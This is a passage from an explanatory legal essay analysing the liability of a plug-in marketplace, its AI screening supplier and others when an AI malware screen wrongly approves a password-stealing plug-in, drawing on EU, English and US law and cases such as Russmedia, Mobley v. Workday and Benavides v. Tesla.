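EU law gives platforms a narrower protection that depends on what they know. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a service that stores material for its users is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, if it acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the service also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business would have recognised the illegality from what it knew.

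Article 7 addresses the incentive that the Prodigy case created. A service does not lose its exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. Article 8 bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store.

Under these articles, the company doesn't lose its exemption just because it screens plug-ins, but it may lose it by ignoring what the screen finds. If the screen rated the plug-in safe, the company probably knew nothing about the theft and keeps its exemption. But suppose the screen scored the plug-in at 0.6 and logged a warning that the code copied passwords, and the company published it because the managers had raised the threshold to 0.7. A claimant could argue that the company knew facts that would have alerted a diligent business. It is unsettled whether a log entry that nobody read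 counts as the company's knowledge, but the company can't safely assume that it doesn't, because it set up the process in which nobody reads the log.

A marketplace that helps to optimise or promote particular offers may also play too active a role to rely on the exemption, as the Court held in *L'Oréal*. A featured place in the store might make the platform's role too active, and perhaps a badge would too. In any case, the exemption covers only information that a user provided, so it does not protect the company for its own words on the badge. England kept a similar hosting exemption from older EU law, but without an express provision like Article 7.

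The Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia* (December 2025). In 2018 someone posted a false advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site. It presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Under the hosting exemption alone, removing it that quickly would normally have been enough to avoid liability.

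The Court held that Russmedia was jointly responsible with the advertiser for the woman's personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Russmedia's terms gave it broad rights to use and distribute the advertisements for its own purposes. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, Russmedia had to refuse publication unless the person described had given explicit consent or another legal exception applied. It could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

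*Russmedia* is almost the reverse of section 230, because it makes checking before publication a legal duty. But that duty depends on the submission itself containing sensitive personal data. The password-stealing plug-in contained none when the marketplace approved it, so the patients could not easily use the ruling, even though the theft exposed their medical records. The ruling would only partly cover the advisers in *Suddeth* if they sued in Europe, because their names and faces are personal data but usually not the sensitive kind that triggers the full duty to check.

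The EU is also making platforms pay for some fraud. In November 2025, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a payment services regulation that will require banks to refund customers in more cases, including when a fraudster impersonates the bank. A platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to compensate the bank for the refund. The largest platforms and search engines will also have to check that companies advertising financial services are authorised to offer them. The regulation includes a long transition period, so these rules do not apply yet.

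A platform's liability to the bank will begin only when someone reports the fraud, so the platform will owe nothing for the first victims of a scam it approved, however careless its screening was. But the rule gives platforms a much stronger reason to read complaints.

### Would liability make platforms screen less?

Defenders of broad immunity warn of a moderator's dilemma, in which a company that could be liable for what it checks finds it safer not to check. They have a good example in *Bouck*, where share buyers had to show that Meta knew it was assisting a fraud and argued that it learned this when it reviewed the advertisements. Meta replied that software had done the reviewing. The judge called this "confounding", because "It was Meta's decision to use technological review tools to screen ads". He accepted that approving a fraudulent advertisement in routine review would often not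 prove knowledge. But one of these advertisements used a well-known bank strategist's name to promise daily returns of 30% to 40%, and he thought that even a cursory look would have raised suspicion.

Tushnet objects that this reasoning penalises Meta for having an automated review instead of none. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) argues that the judge gave too little thought to when a machine can be said to know something. No jury will consider that question in *Bouck*, because the judge dismissed the case in June 2026 under a federal law that blocks most state-law class actions over false statements in share sales. The argument that Meta helped to write the advertisements had defeated section 230, but it also brought the suit within that federal bar.

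The objection is strong against a rule that makes a company liable because it screened something. If such a rule led the marketplace to drop its screen, users would miss ten times as many harmful plug-ins as they do with the screen and the badge.

The objection is much weaker against liability for false statements about screening. The marketplace could avoid that liability by removing the badge but continuing to screen, which would also halve the number of harmful plug-ins that its users miss. If every marketplace had a duty to screen with reasonable care, a company would not benefit from stopping either. However, that duty might make companies reject more submissions, including harmless ones.

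Supporters of liability reply that immunity also creates a bad incentive. A badge leads people to install plug-ins even if the check behind it is poor. If section 230 protects both the careless approval and the claim of safety, a company can profit from the claim without paying for careful checks. Companies have other reasons to screen, such as keeping their customers, and Google built its 10,000 checks while section 230 was in force. But customers can't tell from the number of checks how many harmful apps get through, so a store that screens badly can advertise almost as well as one that screens carefully.

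Goldman responds that plaintiffs can always find some sentence about safety or moderation and claim it was untrue. A company usually cannot prove the sentence true at the start of a case, so it has to go through the expensive exchange of evidence that section 230 was meant to prevent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit added to that burden by dismissing Meta's attempt to appeal immediately against rulings that denied it immunity (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A company in Meta's position may now have to defend the whole case before it can appeal, unless the trial judge certifies an early appeal, as Davila did.

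Producing evidence can embarrass a platform as well as cost it money. State attorneys general sued Meta over alleged misstatements, and a judge allowed experts and former employees to testify about its moderation practices despite its section 230 objection, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230*. If the home user's claim over the badge got that far, he could probably ask for the screen's error rates and the managers' emails from the spring. If he sued for negligence over the same approval, section 230 would probably end the case before anyone had to produce them.

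This drawback is a reason to require plaintiffs to identify a specific false statement and show that they relied on it, as the *Diep* judges did, but a poor reason to protect the statement itself. The greater danger is that companies will respond by telling customers nothing about their screening. A label such as "Scanned by software, not read by a person" would give a plaintiff very little to challenge, and the bookkeeper would learn more from it than from the badge.

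## Negligence and product liability claims over a false approval

If Section 230 or a similar rule doesn't stop the injured patient's claim, she would most likely sue for negligence. According to Lawfare, a claimant in the United States has to show that the defendant more likely than not owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. English law has much the same elements.

### When checking creates a duty

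People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from criminals. If the marketplace sold plug-ins without checking them, it might owe the patient no duty. But a company that chooses to check can acquire a duty to check carefully. The usual American authority for this rule is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow.

Section 323 covers anyone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or if the victim relied on them. Section 324A extends the duty to third parties. The patient could sue under it if the company's carelessness increased the risk to her, if the company had taken over a duty the dental practice owed her, or if she or the practice relied on the check.

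Her best argument is that the practice relied on the badge. That is enough, even though it was the bookkeeper who saw the badge and she never did. It would be much harder to argue that the marketplace had taken over the practice's duty to look after its records.

Whether the company increased the risk depends on whether the comparison covers all plug-ins or only this one. The company could argue that, in the invented figures used earlier, its screening reduces undetected harm tenfold overall. But this plug-in would have been on sale even without screening, and the badge raised from 40% to 80% the chance that nobody would stop it.

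Courts do not extend these duties beyond what the defendant took on. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicone for Dow Corning, the manufacturer it half owned. California's Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical had not undertaken to protect implant patients by doing this research. A supplier that tests its model in general is in a similar position to Dow Chemical, but the marketplace took on more when it put a badge on this particular plug-in.

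English judges have also distinguished between injuries and other losses. In 1986 a surveyor let a cracked cargo ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank about a week later. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo's owners no duty, partly because international rules already divided the risk of losing cargo between its owners and the shipowner. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The patient's position resembles the passenger's, though she is much further removed from the check.

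### A magazine's seal and a certifier's audits

The closest American precedent for the badge is *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). Zayda Hanberry slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes she had bought after seeing them advertised with the Good Housekeeping seal. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry alleged that its owner, Hearst, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Hearst had to take ordinary care before endorsing the shoes because it had lent its reputation to help sell them and profited from doing so.

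The court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, which would have made it pay even if it had been careful. It reasoned that Hearst had endorsed a type of shoe without examining each pair, and one pair might have had a flaw that no test of the design would reveal. This reasoning helps the marketplace less, because every copy of a plug-in version is identical and the screen examined the actual file. But the court also wanted to reserve strict liability for companies that make and supply products, and a marketplace could argue that it isn't one.

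Users can rely on a seal only for what it appears to cover. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (1989), an attacker killed a guest in the car park of a motel that the club's guidebook had listed and rated. The guest's widow lost her suit against the club because the rating did not cover the neighbourhood's safety. "Checked for viruses" would therefore expose the marketplace to fewer claims than "Checked for safety", which a bookkeeper could reasonably take to include a check for password theft.

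European courts have considered whether a certifier is liable when a manufacturer deceives it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade gel. EU law required an authorised certifier to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to do this. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010.

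Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or inspect the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that implants might break the rules had to take all steps necessary to do its job. The Court left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV had received no such evidence. In 2021, however, a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by a large group of other women.

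The *Schmitt* rule about warning signs is easy to apply to an AI screen. A disguised plug-in that scores 0.1 gives the company no reason to look further, but a score of 0.6 is a warning sign, and the managers' new threshold made the system ignore it. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply. PIP could not lawfully sell implants without certification, and the Court reasoned from that law's purpose of protecting patients, whereas no law required the marketplace to screen plug-ins.

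A human inspector charges a substantial fee to visit one factory, while an automated screen may examine 100,000 plug-ins for a few cents each. A court should therefore expect less scrutiny of any one plug-in, but it could reasonably expect more care in setting the approval threshold, because a single bad decision affects every submission.

### Why lost money is harder to recover

The home user lost $900 but suffered no physical harm, so he has no claim under sections 323 and 324A. His loss is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Courts in both countries restrict claims for it.

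*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is the standard English example. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four further melts, because the power cut damaged none of its property in those melts. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses likewise could not recover the income they lost when a huge leak drove residents away.

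Courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses mainly because these losses spread much further than physical ones. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Judges also expect people to protect themselves against such losses by contract. Neither reason fits the home user very well. Thieves emptied his own account, so his loss did not result from someone else's, and he had no chance to negotiate a contract.

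Someone who makes a careless statement can still be liable for the financial losses it causes. Section 552 of the Restatement covers false information that a business supplies to guide others in their business transactions. It protects only the people, or the limited group, whom the supplier intends to guide or knows the information will reach. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court applied this rule to limit claims by investors who had relied on an auditor's report. The dental practice has a better argument than those investors because the company put the badge on the listing to influence the decision to install. Section 552 applies less clearly to the home user because he was not making a business decision.

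England has a similar exception, from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, liability for economic harm generally requires a "special relationship" in which one side has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. The surveyor in *Smith v Eric S Bush* had such a relationship with the house buyer, although she was not his client. The home user could cite the badge as evidence of a similar relationship.

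The patients whose records thieves only copied have no injury and usually no financial loss. In the EU, they could claim compensation for distress under the General Data Protection Regulation, but probably only from the practice that held the records.

### Proving carelessness and its effect

A false approval doesn't by itself prove negligence. Under the test Judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

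Suppose the new threshold let through 50 of the marketplace's 1,000 harmful plug-ins, and the old one would have let through 30. If 200 people install each of the extra 20 and lose $300 each, loosening the screen costs users $1.2 million. Under Hand's test, the managers were careless if keeping the old threshold would have cost $400,000 in staff time and lost sales, but they have a defence if it would have cost $2 million.

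Marketplace operators could not defend themselves merely by showing that other marketplaces screen just as loosely. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tugs had radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

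The patient must also prove that the carelessness caused her harm. This is easy if the log shows that the plug-in scored 0.6, because the old limit of 0.5 would have stopped it. If the plug-in scored 0.3, it would have passed anyway, so the managers' decision did not cause her harm. If the log has no score, she has only the averages. The looser threshold accounts for 20 of the 50 false approvals, so there is a 40% chance that it caused the one that harmed her. That falls short of "more likely than not", so she loses. She would win on the averages alone only if loosening the threshold had more than doubled the number of false approvals. A company that keeps poor records could therefore be better off in court, unless the law compensates for the missing evidence.

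The thieves' crime does not necessarily end the company's responsibility, because the screen was meant to stop criminals. The dentist's part is more awkward, because the company could argue that the patient went to hospital because the dentist prescribed penicillin without asking about allergies. It could also argue that nobody expects an add-on for a note-taking program to cause an allergic reaction. A jury might accept that, although the company knew that some of its customers were businesses with sensitive records.

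### The English legal statement on AI harms

England has had very few court cases about AI liability. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* to help fill this gap. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers unintended harm. It does not bind any court, but judges may well follow it. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the UKJT's earlier statements on digital assets.

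The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A screen that learned from examples fits this definition, but a fixed list of forbidden code probably does not. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the difficulties that autonomy creates: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control.

The UKJT concluded that existing law can deal with these difficulties. Contracts will usually divide liability within a supply chain, and negligence will cover most other cases. Careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are the most exposed. In the marketplace, those are the operator and a supplier that sells a malware screen. The UKJT gives the example of a tool that reads medical scans, whose developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle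 to detect. Malware screens can also make harmful errors that are hard for their users to detect, so the same reasoning probably applies to their developers.

The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable. The UKJT thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty over uses that it could not foresee or that nobody downstream had tested properly. If the marketplace built its screen by prompting a general-purpose model, the marketplace would therefore be the more likely defendant. But many people use these models to look for flaws in code, so the developer could hardly call that use unforeseeable. It would have to rely on the marketplace's failure to test the screen.

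Professionals must take reasonable care in using AI, which includes choosing a suitable system, testing it and supervising its output. They can also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. If the practice's IT contractor approves the plug-in, he could be at fault for trusting the badge without checking the plug-in himself, or for not running a scanner that most contractors use. A&O Shearman question whether courts should second-guess a professional's choice of tools, and expect liability mainly where the choice could have made a major difference.

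The UKJT's analysis of chatbots is the most useful part for the badge. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a company is probably responsible for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf. But someone who only passes on clearly labelled AI output, without claiming to know whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for it. The badge's wording, "Checked for safety", doesn't mention AI and reads as the marketplace's own statement. To judge whether the company was careless, the UKJT would look at how people designed, tested and deployed the system, as well as at its output. So the managers' decisions in the spring are better evidence of carelessness than the false approval itself.

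Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that, when criminals misuse AI, the UKJT compares its developers to knife manufacturers, who are not generally liable for stabbings. But the UKJT thinks developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. A false approval involves both a criminal and an autonomous mistake by the AI. The knife comparison fits it badly, because the thief did not use the screen as a weapon and the company installed it to stop people like him. The patient would rely on the UKJT's exception for defendants who should have prevented the misuse.

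English courts can also help when evidence is missing. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes a principle under which judges treat a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach made the case hard to prove. If the marketplace should have kept the risk score and didn't, the patient need not lose because of the 40% calculation. Experiments might also help, because an expert could run the same plug-in through the same version of the screen at both thresholds, which is impossible with a human inspector's past judgement.

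The UKJT concludes that a developer that issues updates to fix safety risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A screen's supplier might therefore hesitate to send out improvements. A&O Shearman reply that withholding updates is also dangerous, because it makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach if the supplier already owes a duty.

The patient's easiest claim in English law may be against the provider of their treatment rather than the marketplace. Some organisations owe a duty that they cannot delegate, so they are liable even when a contractor or its software makes the mistake. The UKJT gives the example of a hospital trust with a faulty diagnostic tool. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed such a duty for treatment given by self-employed dentists. If the prescription was negligent, the patient could sue the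 provider without proving anything about the screen.

### The supplier: *Mobley v. Workday* and AB 316

The main American case on suppliers of screening software concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

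Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent. By his account, its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process by recommending some candidates to move forward", rather than only applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims that the software disadvantaged protected groups in practice.

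An agent normally acts under the control of the person who appointed it, which is a problem for this theory because employers cannot see how Workday's models decide. Chang answers that employers need only have the right to control the agent, even if they never exercise it. They can switch features off, overrule a rejection or end the contract. He would distinguish suppliers that take a real part in decisions from those that only provide a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone. A screen that rates plug-ins "safe" would, like Workday's software, count as taking a real part in decisions.

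In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the case (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), although Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she removed one plaintiff's race claim. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider class actions. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

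Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined the class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The patient could face a similar defence, because without a log she may be unable to prove that the supplier's model rated this plug-in at all.

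*Mobley* is otherwise of limited help to her. It depends on statutes that make an employer's agent directly liable, and no similar statute covers malware. It also concerns people whom a screen wrongly turned away, whereas she was harmed by something a screen let through. To sue the supplier for negligence, she would still have to show that it owed her a duty. But the case does suggest that a supplier cannot use its customers' final say as a complete defense.

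California also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). AB 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code, with effect from 1 January 2026. It therefore applies to both the operator and the supplier.

The new section probably has little practical effect. An analysis for the California Legislature acknowledged that nobody had tested this defence in court and that defendants had relied on other defences, including Section 230. The section creates no duty of care, and defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The supplier could therefore still blame the managers who changed the threshold, though not the model's independence.

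Connecticut has a narrower rule. Since 1 October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Congress could displace rules like these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a federal duty of care and override state AI laws. Whether it would affect AB 316 depends on the final wording, since AB 316 changes ordinary injury claims and doesn't regulate how companies build AI.

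### Product liability in the United States

A product liability claim can succeed even if the defendant was careful. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), Angela Bolger sued after a laptop battery she had bought from an outside seller on Amazon exploded and burned her. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored and shipped the battery, taken the payment and controlled her contact with the seller. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a 2021 case about a remote control's battery.

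A plug-in raises two further problems. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and strict liability generally covers physical harm but not lost money. The patient could overcome the second problem because she was physically injured, but the home user and the dental practice could not.

English law is narrower still, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law, is reviewing this.

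### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. Under Article 2, as corrected in May 2026, it covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. A plug-in that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it causes harm in 2027.

Article 22 requires member states to have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December. Claimants depend on those laws because a directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that does not give a victim a remedy, the victim may have a claim against the state.

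The plug-in is a product because Article 4 defines software as one. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the volunteer who wrote the free component is not liable for the tampering. The honest developer who built it into her commercial plug-in is liable, because Article 8 makes manufacturers responsible for the components they include.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers everything relevant, including the product's cybersecurity and how the seller presented the product. A plug-in that steals passwords is clearly defective.

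The manufacturer is liable first. If it is outside the EU, its authorised representative or the importer is liable too. If a victim cannot identify any such company in the EU, Article 8 lets the victim ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable.

The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. This matters a great deal when a thief has registered under a false name. The badge might help create that impression, although a clearly displayed developer's name would weaken it.

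**Evidence.** Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant withholds it, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. In a claim over the screen, the company could no longer benefit from hiding the score.

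A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes that defence for software updates within the manufacturer's control, so a developer who adds malicious code later remains liable. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though Article 18 lets countries restrict this defence. It would seldom help the honest developer, because it fails if anyone could have found the tampering, even if she could not.

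Under Article 13, a victim's own fault can reduce a defendant's liability, but the involvement of a third party, such as a thief, cannot. Under Article 15, a contract cannot exclude liability to the victim. Articles 16 and 17 give victims three years to sue from when they knew or should have known the essential facts, and usually no more than ten years from when the product was placed on the market.

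The directive's biggest limit is in Articles 5 and 6, which restrict who can claim and for what:

| Victim and loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home user whose $900 was stolen | No | Lost money alone is not one of the listed kinds of damage |
| Home user whose family photos the plug-in deletes | Yes | The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| Dental practice that spent $60,000 | No | A company is not a natural person, and its data are professional |
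| Patient who went to hospital | Yes | She suffered a personal injury |
| Patients whose records thieves copied | Usually not | Copying does not destroy or corrupt data, although medically recognised psychological harm would count |

The directive covers financial losses, such as the patient's lost wages, when they result from a listed kind of damage. It does not cover the home user's $900, because that loss did not result from an injury or from damage to his property or data.

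The screen may also be a product. Article 4 treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, and using the software commercially for the first time can count as putting it into service. Article 7 also requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and a malware screen is such a product. The patient could therefore argue that a defective screen injured her, regardless of who wrote the plug-in. If the marketplace licensed the screen, she could make the same argument against the supplier.

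She might still lose. People cannot reasonably expect a screen to catch everything, so a single miss would not make it defective, although a threshold that lets obvious warning signs through might. A defendant could also argue that the plug-in injured her and the screen only failed to prevent it. The badge doesn't give her a separate claim under the directive. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held under the 1985 rules that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also excludes information from what counts as a product.

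### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for cases like the home user's, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The directive would have helped people recover lost money where national law allows such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

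The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen clashed over the directive's withdrawal in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative, and hold its manufacturer liable. She wanted a liability act that also covered how companies develop and test AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

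The new product liability directive already treats software much like a phone charger when it injures someone, so the charger is not the best example for van Sparrentak's case. The remaining gap mainly concerns lost money, businesses, and services that are not products. Kokalari's answer does not fill that gap, because the AI Act's fines do not compensate victims and its main duties probably won't apply to a plug-in marketplace. A home user in the EU whose savings disappear still has to prove under national law that the marketplace was careless.

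## How the loss is divided and what the division does to screening

A victim who proves a claim still has to collect the money, and the person most at fault for a false approval has often disappeared. The rules for dividing damages determine who bears that person's share. They also affect screening, because an operator that expects to pay for little of the harm has less reason to prevent it.

### One loss under four rules

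Suppose an architect installs the password-stealing plug-in and thieves take $100,000 from her business account. She gets past every obstacle in contract law, tort law and Section 230. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, who has vanished, 25% on the marketplace, and 15% on the architect, who ignored a warning from her bank. All these figures are invented. Only the marketplace can pay her, and what it owes depends on the rule:

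| Rule | Marketplace pays | Architect's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each party liable only for its own share | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $85,000 | $15,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the missing share divided | $62,500 | $37,500 |
| Enforceable cap at $100 of fees | $100 | $99,900 |

If each party owes only its own share, nobody pays the developer's $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the architect can collect everything except her own 15% from either wrongdoer, so the marketplace pays $85,000 and has to try to recover the developer's share itself. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model statute that few states have followed, offers a compromise. The marketplace and the architect split the missing $60,000 in proportion to their fault, 25 to 15, so she absorbs $22,500 of it.

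Someone has to bear the thief's share of the loss. The marketplace, with a quarter of the fault, can reasonably object to paying that share, but it had more to do with the theft than the architect did.

American states differ on joint and several liability. In California, it covers financial losses such as stolen money, but not pain and suffering. Florida abolished it for most negligence claims in 2006. States also differ on whether a careless company can reduce its share by blaming a criminal. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% of the fault for an assault outside a bar on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. A California appeals court let the bar pay only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman had shot a customer in a Wal-Mart car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the negligent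 businesses shift part of the damages to the gunman. The Florida court's reasoning suits a malware screen, since the screen's purpose is to stop criminals.

The architect's 15% could also matter more than the table shows. Most states would only reduce her damages, but a few, including Virginia, generally bar a negligence claim by anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the loss, so she would collect nothing there. In England she could recover $85,000 from the marketplace. EU countries mostly apply their own rules, but the new product liability directive makes businesses jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable under it for the same damage.

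A party that pays more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others. The marketplace's $60,000 claim against a vanished developer is worthless. Suppose instead that the jury had split the marketplace's 25% into 15% for the marketplace and 10% for the supplier of its AI model. If they also shared the developer's portion in that ratio, the supplier would owe the marketplace $34,000, and the marketplace would bear the remaining $51,000. But if the supplier's contract capped its liability to the marketplace at $5,000, the marketplace would bear $80,000.

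An indemnity can shift even the operator's share of the loss. If the developer were honest and easy to find, contribution would cost the developer $60,000, while a broad, enforceable indemnity would cost the full $85,000. An indemnity from the architect would be stranger, because the marketplace could pay her $85,000 and then demand it back, along with its legal fees.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury recently divided fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, the manufacturer of his car's automated system. The system, Autopilot, steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay attentive. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely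 injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also called the name "Autopilot" misleading.

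Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Together, these were 33% of a total loss of about $129 million, so assigning the rest to McGee saved Tesla about $86 million. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, more than twice what it had saved.

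McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. On 20 February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

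The marketplace's patients resemble Benavides, because they had no part in deciding to rely on the machine. The "Checked for safety" badge, like the name "Autopilot", may also have encouraged users to relax. But a driving case is only a partial guide to a false approval. Tesla had no platform immunity to rely on, and its victims had suffered physical injuries, which are easier to claim for than lost money. McGee could have seen the stop sign by looking up, but the bookkeeper could not have read the plug-in's code. Nobody was trying to deceive Autopilot, whereas a jury in a malicious plug-in case would probably put most of the blame on the thief.

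It also matters whether the victim was partly at fault. Marquette points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla, however badly it had designed the system.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

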